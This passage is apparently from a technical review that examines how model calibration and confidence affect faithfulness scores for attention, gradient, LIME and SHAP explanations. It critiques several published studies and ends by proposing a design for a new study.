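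v(S) = D(P(Y) ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S, Y) − CE(f_S)

The first part is how far the model's output on a blank input is from the overall class frequencies. The second is the mutual information between the model's output and the true class, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the class. The third is the calibration error when only S is visible.

For example, if two classes are equally common and a model outputs 0.5 for a blank input, the first part is zero. If the model, given only the features in S, predicts each class half the time and is right in 80% of cases, its outputs carry 0.19 units of information about the class. But if its confidence is always 0.99, the calibration error is 0.43 and v(S) = 0.19 − 0.43 = −0.24, which makes the features look worse than useless. Lowering the confidence to 0.80 removes the calibration error and raises v(S) to 0.19, without changing the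 features or the predictions.

The second theorem concerns a single explanation. Let φ(x) be the list of scores for an input with d features, and φ*(x) the list one would get if the model were perfectly calibrated under every perturbation. For methods such as LIME and Shapley values, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) ‖φ(x) − φ*(x)‖² ≤ 2 max_S CE(f_S) + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

The left side is the average squared difference between the actual and ideal scores. The right side contains the largest calibration error over all possible subsets of features. Calibrating on intact inputs is therefore not enough, because the full set of features is only one of these subsets, and the largest error may be on another.

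However, the bound is numerically very weak. For δ = 0.05, the last term is about 4.9, whatever the calibration error. For the vision transformer above, ReCalX lowers the bound only from 5.42 to 4.91. A Shapley value computed from probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, so the average squared difference can't exceed 4. If the model were perfectly calibrated, the two explanations would be identical, but the bound would still be about 4.9. The theorem gives a reason to expect calibration to help, but it can't be used to work out how much it helped in any experiment.

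φ* explains a calibrated version of the model, and the calibration uses the true labels. Suppose an overconfident hospital model barely changes its output when half of a scan is black. A faithful explanation of that output should show that it barely changed. The calibrated explanation instead shows how much losing half the scan should have reduced the model's certainty. That may be more useful to a doctor, but it doesn't describe how the original model behaved.

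### Whether recalibration improved the explanations

The most convincing test in the second paper scores the feature rankings without using the recalibrated probabilities. Decker and colleagues ranked the features of tabular datasets by their average Shapley values, then trained new models without the top features. On an electricity price dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from ReCalX and by 24% when it came from the original model. Wherever the two rankings differed, the one from ReCalX led to a larger loss.

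The explanation changed while the scoring stayed the same, so this is a real improvement in finding features that matter for the task. Whether the original model relied on those features is less certain. If two features hold the same information, a model may depend entirely on one of them, but a new model trained without that feature would use the other.

Their remaining measures are less informative about faithfulness. Heat maps for photographs became more stable under slight changes to the image. In the first paper, Shapley values for DenseNet became more plausible, as they agreed better with the regions people considered important (a rank correlation of 0.24 instead of 0.16) and fell slightly more often on the labelled object.

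A single temperature per level also cannot correct a bias towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as showing a tumour. When black patches cover irrelevant areas, the network switches its answer to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Temperature scaling can't switch the answer back. The paper's method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b can differ for each share of removed features.

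MCal reduced this bias in medical images, tables and questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. LIME and SHAP also got better sufficiency scores on brain scans, but those scores could improve even if both methods ranked the features exactly as before. Sridhar and colleagues fit W and b so that the output for a damaged input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. Sufficiency measures almost the same thing, because it is based on how much of the original probability remains when most of the input is removed.

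### Applying this to attention and gradients

ReCalX and MCal target methods that build explanations from perturbed inputs, and Decker and colleagues leave gradient methods to future work. Raw attention, rollout and plain gradients use only the intact input, so calibration on perturbed inputs can't change them. Integrated gradients is a partial exception because it runs the model on a series of faded inputs. If it is used to explain the model's probability, poor calibration on those inputs can affect the scores.

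The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests compare the model's output for an intact text with its output for a damaged one, so miscalibration on damaged texts affects the score of every explanation, including attention. Using a separate temperature for each level of damage would correct the probabilities, but it would also add a drop in probability unrelated to the explanation. Suppose the temperature is 1 for intact texts and 2 for texts with 20% of their words removed. If a prediction has a margin of 5 and removing the rationale doesn't change the logits, comprehensiveness is still 0.993 − 0.924 = 0.069.

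A random set of the same size gets the same extra drop, so the experimenter should compare the rationale with random sets. In a two-class model, the win rate doesn't need the correction. The rationale and the random sets have the same number of words and therefore the same temperature, so correcting for it doesn't change their order. The correction matters more for averages over several rationale lengths, such as AOPC, because each length may have its own temperature.

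Temperature scaling changes the probability a model outputs but not the evidence behind it, so it can't show whether confidence makes the model's attention more or less faithful. To change the evidence, an experimenter has to alter the text or the network, and can then no longer keep what the model relies on fixed.

### Removing attention layers

Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers from five language models with four to eight billion parameters (Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 and two sizes of Qwen-3). They removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers, one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least. Companies prune models this way to make them cheaper to run. The eight datasets covered multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions, sentiment and sentence pairs. For 200 inputs from each dataset, they computed LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations and scored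 their comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They did not test attention or gradient explanations.

Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points. The faithfulness scores varied much more, as these results for LIME show. BoolQ is the set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
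| Llama-3, BoolQ | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2, BoolQ | 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| | 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Llama-2, SST-2 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| | 4 | 0.491 | 0.233 | 0.074 |
| | 12 | 0.491 | −0.012 | −0.110 |

Tropeano and colleagues report that explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and method, and that calibration worsened in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They mainly compared faithfulness and calibration with accuracy rather than with each other, so the study doesn't establish how the two are related, though Brom and Weigang cite it as evidence that they change independently.

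Tropeano and colleagues suspect that lower confidence after pruning explains part of the fall in the scores. The results for Llama-2 on BoolQ would fit this explanation, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency both fell. The results for Llama-3 are harder to explain this way, because removing one layer reversed which of the two scores was larger on average. With two classes, changing the temperature can't reverse that order for a given input and rationale length, because the drop is always larger for the text that leaves the model with the smaller margin.

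That could mean LIME's explanations really got worse, but the scores had almost recovered once three more layers were removed. The version with one layer removed also had unusually low comprehensiveness on several other datasets. Something may have gone wrong with that version or its test run, so its scores are weak evidence that pruning harms explanations.

Stable accuracy can be misleading. Llama-2's accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 0.491 however many layers were missing, which suggests that the model gave nearly every review the same answer, yet its comprehensiveness ranged from −0.01 to 0.25. The LIME scores also covered the words of the prompt, so some rationales may have included the instructions, and removing those can disrupt the task itself.

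Other measurements did not depend on the probability drops. The top words in the explanations changed little after light pruning but overlapped less as more layers were removed. Agreement with human annotations declined only slightly, though each dataset had only 23 annotated texts. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that explanations can remain plausible while becoming less faithful. A change in confidence could produce the same pattern, because it changes comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing which words the explanations rank highest.

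One could check this by adjusting each pruned model's temperature to restore its average confidence to the original level, then scoring the same explanations again. If the scores return to their old level, lower confidence was the main cause. Any remaining gap would suggest a change in how well the explanations fit the model, especially if it also appears in the win rates.

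## How results differ across datasets, models and methods

A link between confidence and faithfulness found with one model on one dataset may not hold elsewhere. Nobody has tested this across many settings, but several studies have compared attention and gradient explanations across tasks, languages and kinds of network. Which method is better often changes with the setting, and the better method in one setting is sometimes no better than picking words at random in another.

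### Seven language models on four English datasets

Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment is the broadest comparison, covering seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates under deletion, in percent, with attention first and gradient second. Base models are trained only to predict the next token, while tuned models are also trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

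| Model | Type | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Base | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 | Base | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Base | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | Tuned | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Tuned | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
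| Mistral | Tuned | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | Tuned | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |
| Average | | 57.2 / 47.1 | 68.8 / 64.7 | 73.5 / 59.4 | 56.4 / 48.5 |

Attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 pairs. It led with every model on the short reviews in SST-2, by 10 points on average, but its average lead was only 4 points on the much longer IMDB reviews. Basu and Chakraborty say that the two methods converge on long text and advise using either one. This advice is roughly right for the four tuned models, whose IMDB win rates run from 69% to 95%. With the three base models, the win rates of both methods stay between 43% and 54%, about the same as choosing words at random.

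The base models may have been bad at the task. The paper gives accuracy only for GPT-2, which got 42% of the IMDB reviews right with the standard prompt, worse than guessing. The operator also affects the results. When retrieval infill replaced deletion, Llama 3.1's attention win rate on IMDB rose from 52.5% to 75.3%, while those of GPT-2 and LFM2 stayed below 50%.

The widest spread is on e-SNLI, where gradient scores won 97.2% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 and 29.5% with GPT-2. The Llama result is reliable, since it was still 90.1% under retrieval infill. But with the same model, gradient scores won only 46.0% of comparisons on SST-2 and 42.2% on AG News. The GPT-2 result is less reliable, because it changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt in the earlier experiment.

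Under deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates are below 50%, and 14 of those 18 belong to gradient scores. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 anti-faithful. But nine of them lie between 45% and 50%. Judging by the published confidence intervals, win rates in that range have a margin of error of about five points either way, so those nine could be due to chance. Of the nine clearer failures, eight belong to gradient scores. Basu and Chakraborty say gradient scores fail because they often peak on a function word at the start of the sentence, like the "a" in the film review.

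The paper recommends gradient scores for topic classification, but in its own deletion results on AG News, attention did better with six of the seven models. Even where a recommendation matches the average results, it can fail badly for a particular model. For example, the paper recommends attention for sentence pairs, but attention gives a worse explanation for Llama 3.1.

### Other languages and BERT

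Attention did somewhat worse in other languages than in English. Basu and Chakraborty also tested sentiment in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, and attention's win rate under deletion fell below 50% in 12 of 41 combinations of model and language, compared with 4 of 28 in English. No model was reliable in every language. Llama 3.1, for example, had the highest attention win rate of the seven models in French (80.8%) and the lowest in German (39.1%). With Mistral in Arabic, attention won 72.6% of comparisons and gradient won 39.9%.

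Tokenization doesn't seem to explain why GPT-2's attention win rate varies between languages. The tokenizer breaks unfamiliar scripts into many small pieces, and it uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English. Yet the win rate was 65.4% in Hindi and only 15.8% in French, where the tokenizer uses 1.8 times as many tokens per character as in English. The French figure is uncertain, because a separate test of rationale lengths appears to put the same win rate at 49.0%. The kind of text also differs by language. The French examples are film reviews, the German ones are customer feedback from social media and the Arabic ones are tweets, so a gap between two languages may have little to do with language.

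The results look much worse for BERT. For this model, Basu and Chakraborty report the share of inputs on which an explanation beat random words by a statistically significant amount. That share was exactly 0% in 17 of the 20 combinations of four methods and five datasets. The exceptions were plain gradients on IMDB (57.4%), attention on IMDB (33.2%) and LIME on SST-2 (11.4%).

The test can hardly produce a small share above zero, so a share of 0% may not mean complete failure. With 100 random sets per input, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. The paper corrects for testing many inputs at once with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which accepts the k smallest of n p-values only if the largest of them is at most 0.10 × k/n. If the correction covers all 500 inputs in a dataset, k must be at least 50 for a p-value of 0.0099 to be accepted. An explanation could then beat every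 random set on 49 inputs and still get 0%. The results fit this reading, since the lowest share above zero is 11.4%. They don't show whether most BERT explanations were useless or only moderately good. A study of confidence that used significance as its score would lose nearly all its information in the same way.

### Whether the top word helps or hurts

Win rates and comprehensiveness depend on which words an explanation ranks highest. A reader of a heat map also wants to know whether a highlighted word counted for or against the prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage", for which the model predicts a negative rating. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map marks both phrases in the same colour,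 even though "good service" counted against the prediction.

Their test takes the part of the input with the largest score w, ignoring the sign, and removes it. Writing p for the probability of the predicted class, they compute

ΔC = p(x) − p(x without that part),

and count a violation if w × ΔC is negative. For example, if "gorgeous" has the largest score and the score is positive, removing it should lower the probability of "positive". If the probability rises from 0.78 to 0.80 instead, the explanation has the direction wrong. The violation rate is the share of inputs on which this happens, averaged over three ways of removing the part.

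Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The older models are convolutional and recurrent networks with a single attention step, plus two systems that answer questions about pictures.

| Scores | Violation rate, older attention models | Violation rate, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Gradient times input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
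| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | not tested | 0.212 |

In the older models, all the gradient-based methods did well, and attention times gradient did best. In the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores, and gradient times input was worse. Only the combinations of attention and gradient kept a clear advantage.

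The transformers' higher violation rates don't by themselves show that transformers are harder to explain, because both transformers answered questions about pictures, while most of the older models classified text. One of the older picture models already had a violation rate of about 40% for raw attention, so much of the increase for that method may come from the task. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence on architecture. They added layers to the older models and kept the datasets (SST and restaurant reviews from Yelp) the same, and violations became more common with depth for almost every method.

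They attribute the weakness of raw attention to its lack of signs. On Yelp, multiplying the attention weights by the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size cut the violation rate from 0.31 to 0.16, which supports this explanation. But multiplying by the size and ignoring the sign cut the rate to 0.15, even though those scores are all positive, like raw attention weights. The size of the gradient probably helps by keeping the top score away from words that have almost no effect, since the direction of their effect is close to random. Multiplying by the full gradient cut the rate to 0.02.

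The violation test is attractive for research on confidence because, in a two-class model, the sign of ΔC stays the same at every temperature, so the flatness of the softmax cannot affect it. The test still needs a random baseline at each level of confidence. Suppose each word in a ten-word review moves the logit margin up or down by 1. A margin of 2 means that six words support the prediction and four oppose it, so a random word with a positive score is a violation 40% of the time. At a margin of 6, eight words support the prediction and two oppose it, so the rate drops to 20%. The violation rate of any method with only positive scores would therefore tend to fall as confidence rises, even if the method ignored the text.

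### The same method in another architecture

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) compared a recurrent network with attention (an LSTM) and RoBERTa on the same eight text datasets. It built on ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, which can make a faithful explanation look wrong when several words carry the same information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", for example, a model may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful explanation would mark only that word as important. After "great" is removed, however, the retrained model can do just as well by using "liked".

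Their remedy is to recompute the explanation after each round. They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, explain the new model, mask the next 10%, and so on until nothing is left. They do the same with random words and compare the two performance curves:

score = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with every word masked)

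If average performance along the curve is 75% for random masking and 65% for the explanation, and the fully masked model gets 50%, the score is 10 / 25, or 40%. A score of zero or below means that the explanation did no better than random. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Dataset | Method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Attention | 36.5 | not tested |
| | Plain gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 |
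| | Integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| SST | Attention | 15.7 | not tested |
| | Plain gradient | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| | Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 |

On SNLI, integrated gradients was the worst method for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa. With the LSTM, attention did much better than integrated gradients on SNLI but much worse on SST. Madsen and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend one method in general and that users have to test each combination of model and task.

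The scores have a known bias because the explanations are for the correct label, so masking can reveal that label. If "bad" is masked in negative reviews but stays in positive ones that say "not bad", the retrained model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. This can make a faithful explanation look less faithful than it is. Like ROAR, the test also can't score single predictions, so it can't compare confident predictions with unconfident ones.

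Image networks show the same dependence on architecture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares four networks that sort maps of silicon wafers into nine defect types. It uses attention rollout to explain ViT, a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM to explain the other three. It scores the explanations by the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better.

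| Network and method | All images | Images that all four networks classify correctly | Random pixel order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.480 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.508 |

On the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly (middle column), the order was the same and the gap did not shrink. This addresses the objection that ViT, as the least accurate of the four, might rely on a few simple features that are easy to highlight.

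That check controls for correctness but not confidence. A network that starts from a lower probability gets a smaller area whatever its heat map looks like, and ViT might have been less sure of its answers. The paper also removes pixels in random order, though for another purpose. If low confidence explained ViT's small area, its area should have been small under random removal too. It was 0.480, in line with the other networks, so most of ViT's advantage must come from the order in which its heat map ranks the pixels.

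The advantage comes more from rollout than from transformers. Grad-CAM on the same ViT scored 0.492, no better than random, and the attention weights of the last layer alone scored 0.367. The advantage also depends on how pixels are removed. These tests set them to zero, which on a wafer map means "no chip here". When blurring replaced zeroing, ViT's area rose to 0.693 and ResNet18 became the best of the four with 0.559. On a second dataset, photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects, rollout on ViT was the least faithful combination (0.770) and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 the most faithful (0.413). Rollout's heat maps were still the most plausible on those photographs, because they overlapped most with the true defects.

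### Text the model was not trained on

Deployed models often meet text unlike their training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one set of reviews and tested it on others. To their surprise, faithfulness scores were often higher on the other sets. The table gives normalised sufficiency averaged over four rationale lengths, and higher scores are better.

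| Training data | Test data | Attention times gradient | Random words | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| SST | SST | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| SST | Yelp | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

When the models trained on Yelp and SST are tested on unfamiliar text, the explanation's score rises for both. For the Yelp model, the score for random words rose even more, which halved the explanation's lead over them. For the SST model, the lead nearly doubled. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend always comparing the score with a random baseline. Attention times gradient was the only method that beat this baseline in all 18 pairs of training and test data. Raw attention sometimes did worse than random words, for instance when a model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews.

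Lower confidence on unfamiliar text could explain the higher comprehensiveness scores, since the softmax is less flat at lower confidence, but it doesn't explain the higher sufficiency scores. If a rationale keeps a fixed share of the margin, its normalised sufficiency falls as confidence falls, whereas random words became much more sufficient when the Yelp model was tested on SST. The paper doesn't report confidence, so its results can't test this explanation directly.

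*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026) compares SHAP with last-layer attention in four BERT-type models, trained on IMDB and, separately, on tweets labelled as hate speech or not. Firmawan and Darnoto replaced the one, three or five words each method ranked highest with mask tokens and recorded the average change in confidence. Masking SHAP's top words changed confidence more in every comparison, so SHAP scored as more faithful than attention. For DeBERTa, the most accurate model, masking the top word changed confidence by 22.8 points with SHAP and 14.1 with attention on IMDB, and by 18.1 and 10.2 on the tweets.

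The design of the comparison favours SHAP, because both SHAP and the test mask words and measure the change in probability. The comparison also had no random baseline. The lower scores for tweets may not mean that the explanations are worse. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, so the model classifies most of them as not hateful. That prediction rests on the absence of hateful words, so removing ordinary words doesn't change it much, and almost any explanation of a confident prediction of this kind would get a low faithfulness score. Carton and colleagues found the same problem with harmless Wikipedia comments.

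### Likely causes, and what they mean for confidence

Text length probably explains a good part of the variation, and some of its effect is purely statistical. This can be shown by assuming that the effects of words on the margin add up, and that the average word in the rationale is better than the average word in the text by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the rationale is the top 20% of words, its expected win rate is about 67% in a 20-word text, where it has 4 words, and about 93% in a 230-word text, where it has 46. The win rate rises even though the ranking is no better word for word, because the rationale's total advantage grows in proportion to its length, while the spread of the random sets' totals grows only with the square root of that length.

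By the same arithmetic, a slight disadvantage gives a win rate of about 33% on the short text and about 7% on the long one. This fits the results for attention under deletion, which range from 45% to 68% on SST-2 and from 44% to 95% on IMDB. If a model tends to be more confident about long reviews, its confident predictions will have more extreme win rates for this reason alone. Explanations of those predictions will look more faithful if the method is slightly better than random and less faithful if it is slightly worse. Pooling datasets strengthens this effect. If both Qwen and GPT-2 are more confident on IMDB than on SST-2, the pooled results for attention would show faithfulness rising with confidence in Qwen and falling in GPT-2.

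The number of classes changes what a given confidence means. One of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used has 3,130 possible answers. A finding from a two-class task, such as "explanations are reliable above 0.9", does not obviously apply to this one. A finding based on the top answer's margin over the runner-up is more likely to transfer, though nobody has checked.

The wording of the prompt and the labels also affects the main table. Each combination reflects both a model and a particular way of prompting it, so some of the gaps between models may come from how well the prompt suited each one. A study of confidence should therefore keep results from different prompts separate.

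Depth affects attention and gradient explanations differently. In a deeper network, attention has more layers in which the representation at a position can stop reflecting the word at that position, and gradients pass through more functions that can saturate. Confidence is directly related to saturation if saturation worsens as evidence for the prediction accumulates, but it has no direct relation to the problem with attention. A result from a recurrent network with one attention step is therefore weak evidence about a 32-layer transformer.

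The choice of operator could directly affect how confidence relates to measured faithfulness. If a review is full of praise, the model may still confidently predict "positive" under deletion, whichever words remain. Under retrieval infill, the same few words have to outweigh any critical ones in the filler. Random sets of words would then differ far more in their effect on the prediction, and a good rationale would be easier to distinguish from them. Explanations of confident predictions could therefore look no better than those of unconfident ones under deletion but clearly better under infill, and both results would be valid.

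### Settings for a new study

Most published comparisons change several of these factors at once, so the causes above are only likely ones. A new study could easily separate them. It could vary length alone by cutting IMDB reviews to one, three and then ten sentences and explaining the same model at each length. It could vary the number of classes alone by taking the AG News articles about business and sport and computing the softmax over all four labels, then over just those two. Both changes also shift the model's confidence, so the study would have to compare predictions with similar margins.

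The models should include a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT and several tuned language models, with each model's accuracy reported for each task. Each language model should be tested with at least three prompts. One dataset should be unlike the training data, because that is where a user would most want a warning sign.

The comparison also needs to include more than one version of attention, since the wafer study found a large gap between the last layer and rollout within one network. Testing the last layer, the average over all layers, rollout, attention times gradient, and two or three gradient methods would add little computation. Four language models, four datasets, three prompts and 500 inputs per combination come to 24,000 inputs. With 50 random sets and two operators, that takes 2.4 million model runs. All the methods can share the random sets, so each extra method adds only 48,000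 runs for its rationales, or 2%, plus the computation for its explanations.

The main result to report is how much the correlation between margin and win rate varies across combinations of model, dataset, prompt, operator and method, alongside the correlation within each combination. Suppose the correlations average 0.10 and have a standard deviation of 0.20 after removing sampling noise. If they follow a bell curve, the correlation is negative in about 31% of settings. A hospital that adopted the rule "trust the heat map when the model is confident" because the average is positive would have a nearly one in three chance of using a model for which greater confidence goes with less faithful heat maps. To find out, it would need to test its own model on its own patients.
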